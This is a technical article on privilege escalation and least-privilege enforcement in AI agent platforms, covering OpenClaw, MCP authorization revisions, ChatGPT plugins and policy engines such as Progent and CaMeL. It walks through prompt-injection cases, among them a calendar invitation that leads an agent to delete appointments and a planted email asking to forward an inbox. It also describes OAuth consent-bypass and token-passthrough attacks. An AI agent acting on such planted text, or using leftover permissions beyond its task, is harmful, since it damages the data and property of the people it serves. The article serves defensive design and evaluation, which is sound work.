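# Privilege escalation and least-privilege enforcement in AI agent tool and plugin platforms

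## How an agent platform decides who may do what

An agent platform is software that runs a language model in a loop and carries out the tool calls the model produces. A tool call is a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments, such as "update event" with a date and a time. Some tools come with the platform, and others come from plugins, which connect the platform to outside services such as mail, calendars or door locks. Several people and devices often share one platform, and each should be able to do only some things. Privilege escalation occurs when a caller, or the agent itself, does more than it should be able to do. The main design rule against it, least privilege, is decades older than language models.

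In an invented household, clients, devices, plugins and the agent connect through a server called the gateway. The owner's phone has one scope (a named permission attached to a token or connection), called read, which lets it show past conversations and the state of the system but not give the agent work. The laptop has the admin scope, so the owner can use it to instruct the agent, change the configuration and approve new devices. Each device went through pairing, an approval step that registers the device with the gateway and records what it may do. These recorded permissions are the device's approved baseline. Each device also has its own device token as a credential. When the owner installed a calendar plugin, the calendar service issued it a token for reading and editing every event in the owner's account. This layout is partly based on OpenClaw, a platform that people run on their own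 machines, whose *Operator scopes* also describes the pairing record as the durable source of a device's approved roles and scopes.

### One tool call, from the laptop to the calendar

On the laptop, the owner types a request to move Thursday's dentist appointment to Friday at ten. Before sending it, the laptop has to open a connection to the gateway. As a first check, the gateway can verify the device token, look up the pairing record and give the connection the scopes listed there. Clients often state what access they want as well. Under OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, every client declares a role and scopes in its opening exchange. This is harmless as long as the server treats the declaration as a request and compares it with the record.

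The sentence then arrives as a call to one of the gateway's methods, and the gateway can check whether the connection's scopes cover that method. The phone would fail this check. But checking only the method can be too coarse, because one method may carry requests with very different consequences. In OpenClaw, sending a chat message requires only write scope, but a chat command that changes the configuration also requires admin scope.

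Next, the gateway passes the sentence to the model with a list of tools, and it can leave out any that the caller may not use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to call external tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a tool server to shorten its list in the same way, based on the scopes that come with the request. A shorter list makes a wrong call less likely, but a later check still has to refuse calls to tools that were not on the list.

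The model answers with a call to the calendar plugin. Training or instructing the model to refuse whatever the caller may not do is a weak safeguard. As Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, if the model correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can work on the remaining 1%, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. The model also reads outside text, including calendar invitations written by strangers, and that text can steer it.

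The dependable checks therefore run in ordinary code around the model. A policy engine between the model and the plugin can inspect the tool and its arguments, then apply stated rules to allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person. The client can also ask the owner to approve the call. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, a human should always be able to deny a tool call, and clients should show the inputs before sending them.

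After that, the plugin can run its own check. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires tool servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, but earlier rules made authorization optional, so a server built to them may be unable to identify the caller.

Finally, the calendar service receives a valid token with the right to edit events, and it moves the appointment. The exchange contains no information about the laptop, so the service would have received the same data if the phone had somehow started the call.

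### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Computer security has long distinguished authentication from authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial written for shared mainframes, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorization is granting a principal access to something, and a principal is the entity that holds such grants and is accountable for their use.

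One person can be several principals. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user with access to valuable information who, to prevent accidents, prefers to log in under a second identity without that access when doing unrelated work. The owner's phone and laptop are likewise separate identities, and the gateway has to identify the device, not just the owner, to decide what to allow. If several clients use the same gateway password, called a shared secret, the gateway can verify that a caller knows the password but can't tell the phone from the laptop.

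Deciding who may do what is harder with agents, because an agent acts for someone and may also need its own identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists identification, authentication and authorization of agents as separate open questions. One of the questions is how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

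Checks take time, so systems save their results. When the laptop connects, the gateway verifies the token once, marks the connection as admin, and from then on looks only at that mark. Suppose the laptop connects at eleven and a thief takes it at noon. The owner then reduces the laptop's entry on the gateway machine to read access, but the thief still has admin access because the connection made at eleven is still marked as admin.

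Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They wanted designers to be sceptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of an authority check, because the system must then update every remembered result when authority changes. They also compared a guard who holds a list of the people who may enter with one who admits anyone with a valid ticket. They observed that most real systems combine the two by having a guard with a list hand out temporary tickets for lower-level guards to accept. The system must then keep the list and the tickets consistent. In the household, the pairing record is the list and the open connection is the ticket. Cancelling tickets at once can severely disrupt someone in the middle of legitimate work.

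Two platforms had written remedies into their rules by late 2026. According to the October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, a gateway that assigns named roles to people closes a person's open connections as soon as an administrator changes that person's role. The current limits apply when the person reconnects, so the remedy depends on the gateway checking permissions correctly at that point.

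The Model Context Protocol (MCP) went further and has no protocol-level session, so each request carries its own credentials. A server that must keep something between calls, such as a shopping cart, issues a state handle, an identifier that later requests can quote. MCP guidance describes the handle as "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's right to the cart on every call. On a server that doesn't authenticate callers, the handle is the only protection, so it should be hard to guess and should expire. OpenClaw's *Trust model* likewise treats session keys as a way to route messages that grants no authority.

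### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege comes from the same 1975 tutorial, in which Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage an accident or error can do, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless it has been explicitly permitted. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock somebody out, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design closely.

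The phone passes that check easily. The calendar plugin does less well because moving a dentist appointment requires editing only one event, but the plugin's token can edit every event in the account.

Unneeded authority of this sort is most dangerous in a program that takes instructions from others. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account, a story it describes as "nearly true". About eleven years earlier, the timesharing company Tymshare had a compiler that customers could run, and a customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler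 to overwrite the bills because it had the licence.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It also cannot refuse to write to its own directory, since some callers have legitimate access to it. Banning the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new one. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff added the licence.

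The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and its caller, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could not pass one for the billing file without already having it. Hardy had a stake in this solution as senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS system was based on capabilities, but his explanation of the problem holds whether or not one accepts the solution.

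A confused deputy is a program with broad authority that is led to use that authority for a caller who lacks it. The calendar plugin can become one because it holds a powerful token from the owner and takes arguments from whoever started the call. Unless the gateway identifies the caller, the plugin cannot limit itself to what that caller may do. The Model Context Protocol (2026) authorization rules cover the same danger for tool servers that stand between a client and an outside service. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when several agents work together, the deputy can be an agent with stronger tools that acts on another agent's message.

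### Two meanings of privilege escalation

Privilege escalation traditionally means exceeding the permissions one was granted. On a Unix machine, for example, a user might exploit a bug to access another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to become root, the user with full control of the system (vertical escalation). Ji and colleagues use the term for any agent action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Writers on agents use both senses, often without saying which, and a system can have either problem without the other.

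In the first case, the phone reconnects to the gateway and claims admin scope, and a faulty gateway accepts the claim without checking the pairing record. The owner then uses the phone to ask for the dentist appointment to be moved to Friday, and the agent makes the one correct call. No action went beyond the task, so under Ji and colleagues' definition no privilege escalation occurred. Under the older definition it did, because the phone gained administrator rights without approval, and whoever picks it up next can reconfigure the house. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records a real case of this fault in OpenClaw, where a device could obtain administrator scope before anyone had approved its pairing.

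Suppose the gateway works perfectly, and the laptop's owner asks the agent to summarise tomorrow's events. One event is an invitation from a stranger. The model mistakes text in its description for an instruction, and the agent deletes the week's appointments. The laptop is an approved administrator and the plugin's token covers deletion, so the call passes every check against the record. The deletion exceeds no grant, even though the task only required reading the calendar.

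Both can also happen in a single attack. Ji and colleagues built a smart home in which an agent served an owner and guests, with tools for leaving messages and opening the front door. They combined the owner's request to read the guests' messages with a guest's instruction to open the door. The attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model to resist such instructions. The guest used an agent whose task was to read messages to open a door that guests had no permission to open.

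For the phone, the gateway needs only its own records, because it compares the scope with the approved baseline and gets the same answer every time. For the laptop, those records don't help, and the check has to take the task into account. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this was easier with phone apps, because an app serves a fixed purpose and its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's purpose depends on what the user asks for. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else, even though the user's GitLab session allows far more. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change again, and by then the agent has read pages that an attacker may have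 written. Clearing the agent's memory before working out the new permissions is secure, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take.

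## Plugins, consent screens and access tokens, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023 and left most decisions about permissions to plugin developers. The announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, listed harmful or unintended actions among the risks and described attacks staged by testers as one safeguard. OpenAI closed the plugin system in 2024, but designers of later systems faced the same problems with consent and credentials.

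Each developer published a manifest, a short file containing a description of the plugin for users, another for the model, the authentication method and the address of a second file listing the plugin's functions. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT gave the model the description written for it and the list of functions. The model picked a function and filled in the arguments, and ChatGPT sent the call to the developer's server. A user who enabled a calendar plugin to look up one date also enabled any function it had for deleting events.

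Some plugins used a service-level credential, a single key held by both OpenAI and the developer's server. In *Service level authentication*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer understood the key as a way to confirm that requests came from OpenAI. *OpenAI Chat Plugin 認証についてドキュメントを読んでみた*, a developer's notes in Japanese on OpenAI's documentation, reproduces a sample plugin's check, in which the server compares the key in each request with a single stored value. The key let the server distinguish ChatGPT from other callers, but it was the same for every ChatGPT user, so the server could not use it to tell those users apart.

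Other plugins used OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token and sends it with each later call. A developer explained in *OAuth via different website* that the manifest had to contain one address where the user went to give permission and another that OpenAI called to fetch the token. The manifest also listed the scope, which is the access the plugin requested. In an example from *"Couldn't find manifest" on adding Oauth details*, the scope covers the user's email address. Since the manifest held one fixed set of scopes, a calendar plugin with a single editing function would have had to ask every user for editing rights at the start. Logto, which makes login software, pointed out that ChatGPT's requests also didn't name the service that the token was for.

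For *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) collected the manifests of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, read them along with the plugins' function lists, and tried out the plugins that looked risky. Without claiming that any developer intended harm, they counted 27 plugins that could have helped an attacker take over a user's account at another service and 35 that could have collected excessive data about users. Two more, which managed users' servers, could have given an attacker control of those machines. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its key to the list of keys allowed to log in to their server, and ChatSSHPlug asked for a password or private key. Users had to give these plugins control of the whole server even for a small task. Iqbal and colleagues recommended OAuth or something similar for such cases.

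Plugins in the same conversation could also access each other's material. In the researchers' test, PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into documents, received login credentials in the conversation. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing product listings, included an instruction to reply only in English. ChatGPT then did so for the rest of the session, even though the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin.

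OpenAI required a confirmation step before a plugin changed a user's data, but the plugin's developer had to build it, so the safeguard depended on the party it was supposed to restrain. Iqbal and colleagues wanted the platform to run its own permission model, as phones do, and to isolate plugins from one another. OpenAI replied that the issues they raised posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform.

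According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them after March 19, 2024, and existing conversations ended on April 9. OpenAI later reused the name "plugins" for add-ons built as MCP tool servers. In *Authentication*, its documentation for these newer plugins, OpenAI tells developers to authenticate users wherever a plugin exposes customer data or can make changes, and to follow MCP's OAuth rules when doing so.

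### Who issues the token: MCP from March 2025 to July 2026

OAuth divides the work of granting access among three parties. The client requests access, the authorization server prompts the user for consent and issues the token, and the resource server holds the data and checks the token. In MCP, the client is part of the agent platform, and the tool server is the resource server.

The March 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* also allowed the tool server to be the authorization server, and its main example assumed this. A tool server for an outside calendar service could send the user to the calendar company for consent, keep the token it got back, and issue a separate token to the client. The server's developer had to build logins, consent and token storage as well as the tools. The revision required servers to validate tokens but did not specify a check that a token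 was meant for the server that received it.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol defined tool servers as resource servers and had an authorization server issue the tokens. The authorization server can be a separate system, such as a company's existing login service. One authorization server may issue tokens for many tool servers, so a token issued for one could work at another unless its intended recipient is checked. The revision required clients to name the tool server when requesting a token, and tool servers to reject tokens issued for any other server.

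The November 2025 revision let a client request permissions in stages. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists this "incremental scope consent" among the major changes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), a tool server that refuses a call should name the scopes the call needs, and the client can then request them. The revision also introduced a way for a client to identify itself to an authorization server it has not dealt with before.

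The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed protocol sessions and added checks on which authorization server the client is dealing with. *2026 07 28 release candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presented the authorization changes as closer alignment with ordinary OAuth deployments. For example, if a tool server moves to a new authorization server, the client must register again and may not reuse its old credentials there. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and considers none of them new to OAuth. Tabata argues that they matter more in MCP because one client may deal with many tool servers and authorization servers belonging to different organizations.

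Authorization remains optional in the July 2026 revision, and the OAuth rules cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A tool server that runs as a local program under the client should instead take its credentials from its environment.

### One grant, from discovery to step-up

Suppose the household's gateway connects as a client to a calendar tool server under the July 2026 rules, and the owner asks what is scheduled for tomorrow.

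The gateway calls the tool server without a token. The server rejects the call with HTTP status 401, meaning a valid token is required, and points to a document that names its authorization server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the rejection should also name the required scope, here "events:read". The gateway looks up the authorization server's addresses and records its identifier for later comparison.

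The authorization server then has to identify the client requesting access. When the two have no prior relationship, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends using a web address as the client's ID. At that address, the client's developer publishes a file listing the client's name and the addresses to which the server may send the user back. The server fetches this file and compares it with the request. The file proves who controls the web domain, but a client on the user's own computer usually receives the reply at a local address, and the file cannot prove which local program is listening there. A hostile program can therefore present a well-known client's ID, and the user will see that client's name on the consent screen. Under MCP guidance, authorization servers should show the return address clearly and add a warning when it is local, but both measures rely on the user noticing something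 odd.

To get the owner's consent, the gateway opens a browser at the authorization server with a request that states the scope and identifies the tool server in a "resource" field. The owner logs in and approves read access, and the authorization server sends the browser back to the gateway with a short code. To get an access token, the gateway must present both the code and a secret it created at the start. The secret requirement, called PKCE, prevents anyone who intercepts only the code from using it.

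PKCE fails if a malicious authorization server tricks the gateway into sending it a code issued by an honest one, because the gateway sends the PKCE secret with the code. The gateway therefore checks that the server identifier in the reply matches the one it recorded before it sends the code. This works only if the honest server includes its identifier, which the July 2026 revision recommends but does not yet require.

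The tool server receives the request again, this time with a token, and decides whether to accept it. OpenAI tells plugin developers to treat every incoming token as untrusted and to check its signature, issuer, expiry, scopes and audience. The audience is the service for which the authorization server issued the token. If the household's door lock has a tool server that uses the same authorization server, the audience check stops that tool server from accepting the calendar token. The server repeats the checks on every request, as complete mediation requires. Model Context Protocol guidance lists relying on a token's scopes alone, without authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake. For example, when a token permits editing events, the server still has to check whether this user may edit a colleague's event.

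The owner then asks the agent to move the dentist appointment. The token covers only reading, so the server rejects the request with HTTP status 403, the error "insufficient_scope" and the name of the missing scope, "events:write". Servers can work out the necessary scopes from the call's arguments, and they should name all of them in one refusal so that the user does not face several consent screens for one operation.

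In step-up authorization, the gateway asks for further scopes only after such a refusal. It adds "events:write" to the scopes it has already requested, opens the consent screen again, obtains a new token and retries the call. It should give up after a few attempts. This enforces least privilege better than the fixed scope in a 2023 manifest, because an owner who only looks at the calendar never grants editing rights.

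WorkOS, a company that sells login services, stresses that step-up authorization widens a token's scopes without checking how recently or how strongly the user authenticated. A thief with the owner's laptop could approve the wider scopes if the browser were still logged in. An authorization server can require a fresh login, but MCP defines no way for the tool server to request one in the refusal that triggers step-up authorization.

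Platforms also differ in how they signal the refusal. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer noticed that OpenAI's documentation put the error inside the tool's result, whereas MCP's rules use HTTP status 403. OpenAI still requires an error in the result before ChatGPT opens its consent window for a particular tool. If a server follows only the MCP rule, a ChatGPT user's call may fail without the consent window opening.

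### The consent-skipping proxy and token passthrough

MCP guidance emphasizes two faults in tool servers that sit between clients and an outside service. Suppose an independent developer runs the calendar tool server as a proxy that passes calls from many clients to the calendar company. The company identifies the proxy as one OAuth client with one fixed ID, whichever program made the request.

When the owner first gives consent, the company's authorization server records it in a browser cookie. Later, an attacker registers a new client with the proxy, using a return address the attacker controls, and persuades the owner to click a link that starts an authorization request. The company's server finds the cookie for the proxy's ID and skips the consent screen. The proxy sends its own code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access to the owner's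 calendar.

This is Hardy's confused deputy with consent in place of a file licence. The owner consented to the proxy acting for one client, and the proxy used that consent for another. The company's server cannot detect the error because it receives the same ID both times. The proxy therefore has to confirm that this user has approved this client, and that check is missing.

Model Context Protocol guidance requires the proxy to keep a record of the clients each user has approved and to check it before sending the user to the outside service. If the user has not approved the client, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes requested at the outside service and the return address. It must reject any return address that does not exactly match the registered one. It must also tie the approval to the request with a single-use random value, set only after the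 user approves, because otherwise an attacker could craft a request that bypasses the consent page.

The attack depends on dynamic client registration, the open registration of new clients at the proxy. The July 2026 revision deprecates this method but keeps it for older systems, so proxies that offer it still need the fix.

Token passthrough, the other fault, occurs when a tool server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards it to the outside service. The outside service still checks the token, but the tool server may be unable to read a token issued for another service, and then it cannot tell its clients apart. The outside service's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong party. Limits that the tool server places on its callers, such as a maximum number of requests, can lose their effect, and anyone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay for extracting data.

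To fix this, the tool server must reject any token whose audience is not the tool server itself. When it calls the calendar company, it must act as a client itself and use a separate token from the company's authorization server. Each service then receives a token meant for it and can identify its immediate caller.

However, the separate token means the proxy must match each incoming token to the right outgoing one. The proxy may hold calendar tokens for hundreds of users, and the company will accept any of them, so a mismatch would open one user's calendar to another. The audience check cannot detect a mismatch, because each token is valid at the service that receives it.

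### After the owner withdraws consent

Suppose the gateway obtains a one-hour access token at 11:00, and the owner withdraws consent at the authorization server at 11:10. The token's signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scopes do not change, so a tool server that checks only these will accept the token until noon. The tool server could check the token with the authorization server on every call, which would add an exchange each time, but MCP's rules do not require this. RFC 7009, OAuth's standard for revoking tokens, is not among the standards on which the July 2026 authorization rules build.

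The main limit is therefore the token's lifetime, and the Model Context Protocol has recommended short-lived access tokens since 2025. Short lifetimes would be inconvenient if users had to consent again whenever a token expired. In *Plugin ID for Oauth improvements*, a developer of a 2023 plugin described having to uninstall and reinstall it each time its token expired.

A refresh token avoids this because the client can exchange it at the authorization server for a new access token without involving the user. If the owner has withdrawn permission, the server can refuse the exchange. When the client cannot keep a secret, as with most programs on a user's computer, the server must replace the refresh token at every use. If a thief and the real client both try to use the same token, the later attempt fails and can alert the server.

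The June and November 2025 revisions already required this replacement, so WorkOS slightly overstates the case when it describes refresh behaviour before July 2026 as undefined, with every implementation handling it differently. Those revisions did not explain how a client should ask for a refresh token. The July 2026 revision does, and it warns clients not to assume that they will get one. As Tabata observes, agents may continue working long after the user's initial interaction, and refresh tokens make this possible, though they also let an agent keep its access long after the owner has stopped thinking about it.

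After a user withdraws consent, the client may still have an access token that is valid for some minutes, a refresh token that the authorization server should now refuse, and its registration as a client. It also keeps any data it has already read. For example, revoking a token does not remove calendar entries from a conversation's history, so the model can continue to use them.

With a proxy, the owner has to revoke two grants, one between the client and the proxy and one between the proxy and the calendar company. If the owner revokes only the first, the proxy may still hold a working calendar token. If the owner revokes only the second, the client's token remains valid at the proxy, which could still serve stored data. The March 2025 revision addressed the second case by requiring a server to check the status of the third-party token before honouring its own. The June revision removed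 this requirement along with the rest of the flow in which tool servers issued their own tokens.

People are slower to revoke broad tokens. Model Context Protocol guidance warns that revoking a token with every permission interrupts every task that depends on it. An owner who suspects a problem with the agent's editing would hesitate to revoke a token that the morning summary also needs.

### Why a grant grows during a long task

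MCP's rules favour uninterrupted work over least privilege in two places. The first is the initial request, where the client requests every scope in the tool server's published list if the server's first refusal names no scope. The rules leave the choice of scopes to the authorization server and the user because a general-purpose client has no built-in information about a particular service, such as a calendar, to determine which scopes it needs. The published list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires. If a developer lists every scope instead, clients will request them all, and a user in a hurry may well approve.

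The other is step-up authorization, in which the client requests all the scopes it requested before plus any named in the latest refusal, so the requested set never shrinks.

The rule exists because the alternative failed in practice. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Ahmet Soormally, an engineer at WunderGraph, a company that turns existing interfaces into MCP tools, reports testing the official TypeScript example client against a server with separate scopes for each tool. The client read employee records, then tried to update one. The server rejected the update and specified the write scope. The client requested only that scope and received a token that could write but no longer read. Its next read failed, so it requested the read scope and lost the write scope. This cycle repeated endlessly, with the browser opening a new consent screen each time.

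The November 2025 revision had tried to prevent this by recommending that a server's refusal repeat the scopes the client already had. Soormally objected that a server would then have to inspect each client's current token, and that the refusal would no longer describe the operation. Under RFC 6750, the standard behind this kind of refusal, the server names the scopes necessary for the requested resource. Soormally therefore proposed that the server list the scopes an operation requires and the client add them to those it has already collected. The July 2026 revision adopted the same approach, and the Model Context Protocol draft online at the end of October 2026 kept it.

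The loop shows that a client must keep permissions it still needs, but the rule also applies to permissions it has finished with, which the loop gives no reason to keep. Suppose the agent reads the calendar on Monday, moves an appointment on Tuesday and shares the calendar with a guest on Wednesday. On Thursday it needs only read access to summarise the next day's events, but its token still lets it edit and share the calendar. If one of those events contains a stranger's instructions, the agent could act on them with the permissions left over from its earlier tasks.

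The authorization server may slow the growth in scopes by granting fewer than the client requests, and tool servers should accept the reduced tokens. The user can also decline the request. But the rule combines scopes that the client previously requested, whether or not the user granted them, so a scope the user refused can reappear on a later consent screen. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that clients remember recent refusals, but this helps only when clients follow it. The step-up rules include no instruction for a client to give up a scope once the operation that needed it is over.

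A client could avoid both the loop and the growth by keeping separate tokens for reading and editing and choosing between them for each call. That would address Hardy's complaint that the compiler could not specify which authority it was using. The client would have to keep track of both tokens and reliably decide which one to use, and it could not leave that decision to a model that has just read a stranger's invitation.

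## Policy engines that check each tool call, 2025 to early 2026

During 2025, several research groups moved the decision whether to allow each tool call out of the model and into separate code, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering a product that does the same. They assumed that a model will sometimes follow instructions planted in the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed pieces of commands into web forms, and the database ran them as part of the developer's own command. Developers stopped this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this fix does not work for language models. Ordinary language has no grammar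 that separates instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Attempts to filter the text or harden the model had a poor record by then. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Attackers who knew how each defence worked succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer models may resist better, but attackers can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

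### A calendar policy and two calls

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that the platform should authorize each tool call when the agent makes it, because only then does the platform know who is making the request, which tool is being called and with what arguments. In the household example, the gateway intercepts the model's call before it reaches the calendar plugin. The policy engine checks the caller's attributes from the verified token, the tool's name and the arguments against its rules. It then allows the call, denies it or, in some engines, asks a person.

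AWS's engine uses Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. This Cedar policy, with shortened names, follows the pattern in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Calendar__move_event",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"household"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("device") &&
  principal.getTag("device") == "laptop" &&
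  context.input.calendar == "personal"
};
```

The three lines in parentheses name the caller, the tool and the gateway. The conditions below compare a tag from the caller's token and an argument of the call. Suppose a similar rule permits reading events and the household has no other rules.

The owner, on the laptop, asks the agent to move the dentist appointment, and the model calls the tool that moves events on the personal calendar. The call meets every condition in the policy, so the engine allows it. Later the owner asks for a summary of tomorrow's events, and a stranger's invitation leads the model to call the tool that deletes them. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and no rule permits deletion. The plugin's token still covers deletion, as it did when the same invitation wiped out the week's appointments, but the call never reaches the plugin.

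If the invitation had told the model to move every appointment to next year, the policy would have allowed each call, because the laptop may move events and the engine has no information about what the owner asked for. The household could add a forbid rule for changes it never wants, since one matching forbid rule in Cedar overrides any number of permits. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so another part of the platform would have to put any question to the owner.

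### Progent: rules that follow the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing information by writing a new policy for each task, using a rule language designed for tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool, sets conditions on the tool's arguments and gives a fallback for calls it blocks. Conditions can compare values, check membership in a list or match a text pattern. The engine tries forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or, by default, return an explanation so that the agent can try another way.

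A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it reads any outside text. In the main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes a wider policy that allows tools for reading emails, looking up the Slack name and posting. After the agent finds that the Slack name is "alice", the model proposes a narrower policy that allows posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, and the model may propose a policy that allows this too.

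Ordinary code decides which of these proposals take effect. A new policy is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refuses. Progent applies narrowings at once and holds expansions for approval, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. In MCP's step-up authorization, by contrast, the set of scopes a client requests only grows.

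The solver cannot determine whether an expansion is good or bad. In the example, the legitimate request for more tools and the attacker's request both arrive by email, and whoever approves expansions has to tell them apart.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) report in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* that, when nobody attacked, agents completed 79.4% of AgentDojo tasks without Progent and 76.3% with it. Under attack, they completed 54.0% without it and 61.3% with it. Progent plausibly helps under attack because an agent whose harmful call fails receives a reminder of the user's task and returns to it.

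These results provide little evidence about monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in the main experiments to imitate a careless user. The protection must have come from the policies the model wrote, and the first policy without updates cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Denying every expansion gave the lowest attack success of the automatic settings, and human review of the first policy and every expansion brought it to zero. Review may not take much effort, since only 6% of updates were expansions. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so a person who didn't already know the tools might also have approved them.

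By design, Progent does not stop attacks that use only permitted tool calls. If a user asks the agent to buy a kettle, for example, a seller can plant text that steers it to one of several acceptable kettles, and the purchase breaks no rule. Users can run Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy does not check calls to tools built into the agent.

Narisetty and colleagues object that developers of such defences mostly test them against attacks that predate the defence, the same method that had made the twelve broken defences look strong. They wrote an attack aimed at Progent and ran it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it covers one weak model and one attack template, and they did not test stronger,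 automatically optimized attacks.

The evidence on usefulness is less favourable. *AgentDojo*'s tasks often have goals that are clear from the request, which makes it easy to write a policy in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) used more open-ended tasks. With no attack under way, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed only 13.33% of them under Progent. It completed a quarter of the GitHub tasks and none of the shopping tasks. The difficulty of the tasks explains some of these failures, but the small loss on AgentDojo does not reliably predict what a household would see.

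### Conseca and CaMeL

In Conseca, which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian presented in 2025, a model also writes a policy for the task using only trusted context, and ordinary code enforces it. According to Shi and colleagues, Conseca cannot offer monotonic confinement because it lacks a deterministic check on that policy.

Adopting CaMeL means rewriting the agent. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, while a separate model without tools processes the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, so a planted instruction cannot add a step. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the CaMeL agent completed none of *AgentDyn*'s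 tasks.

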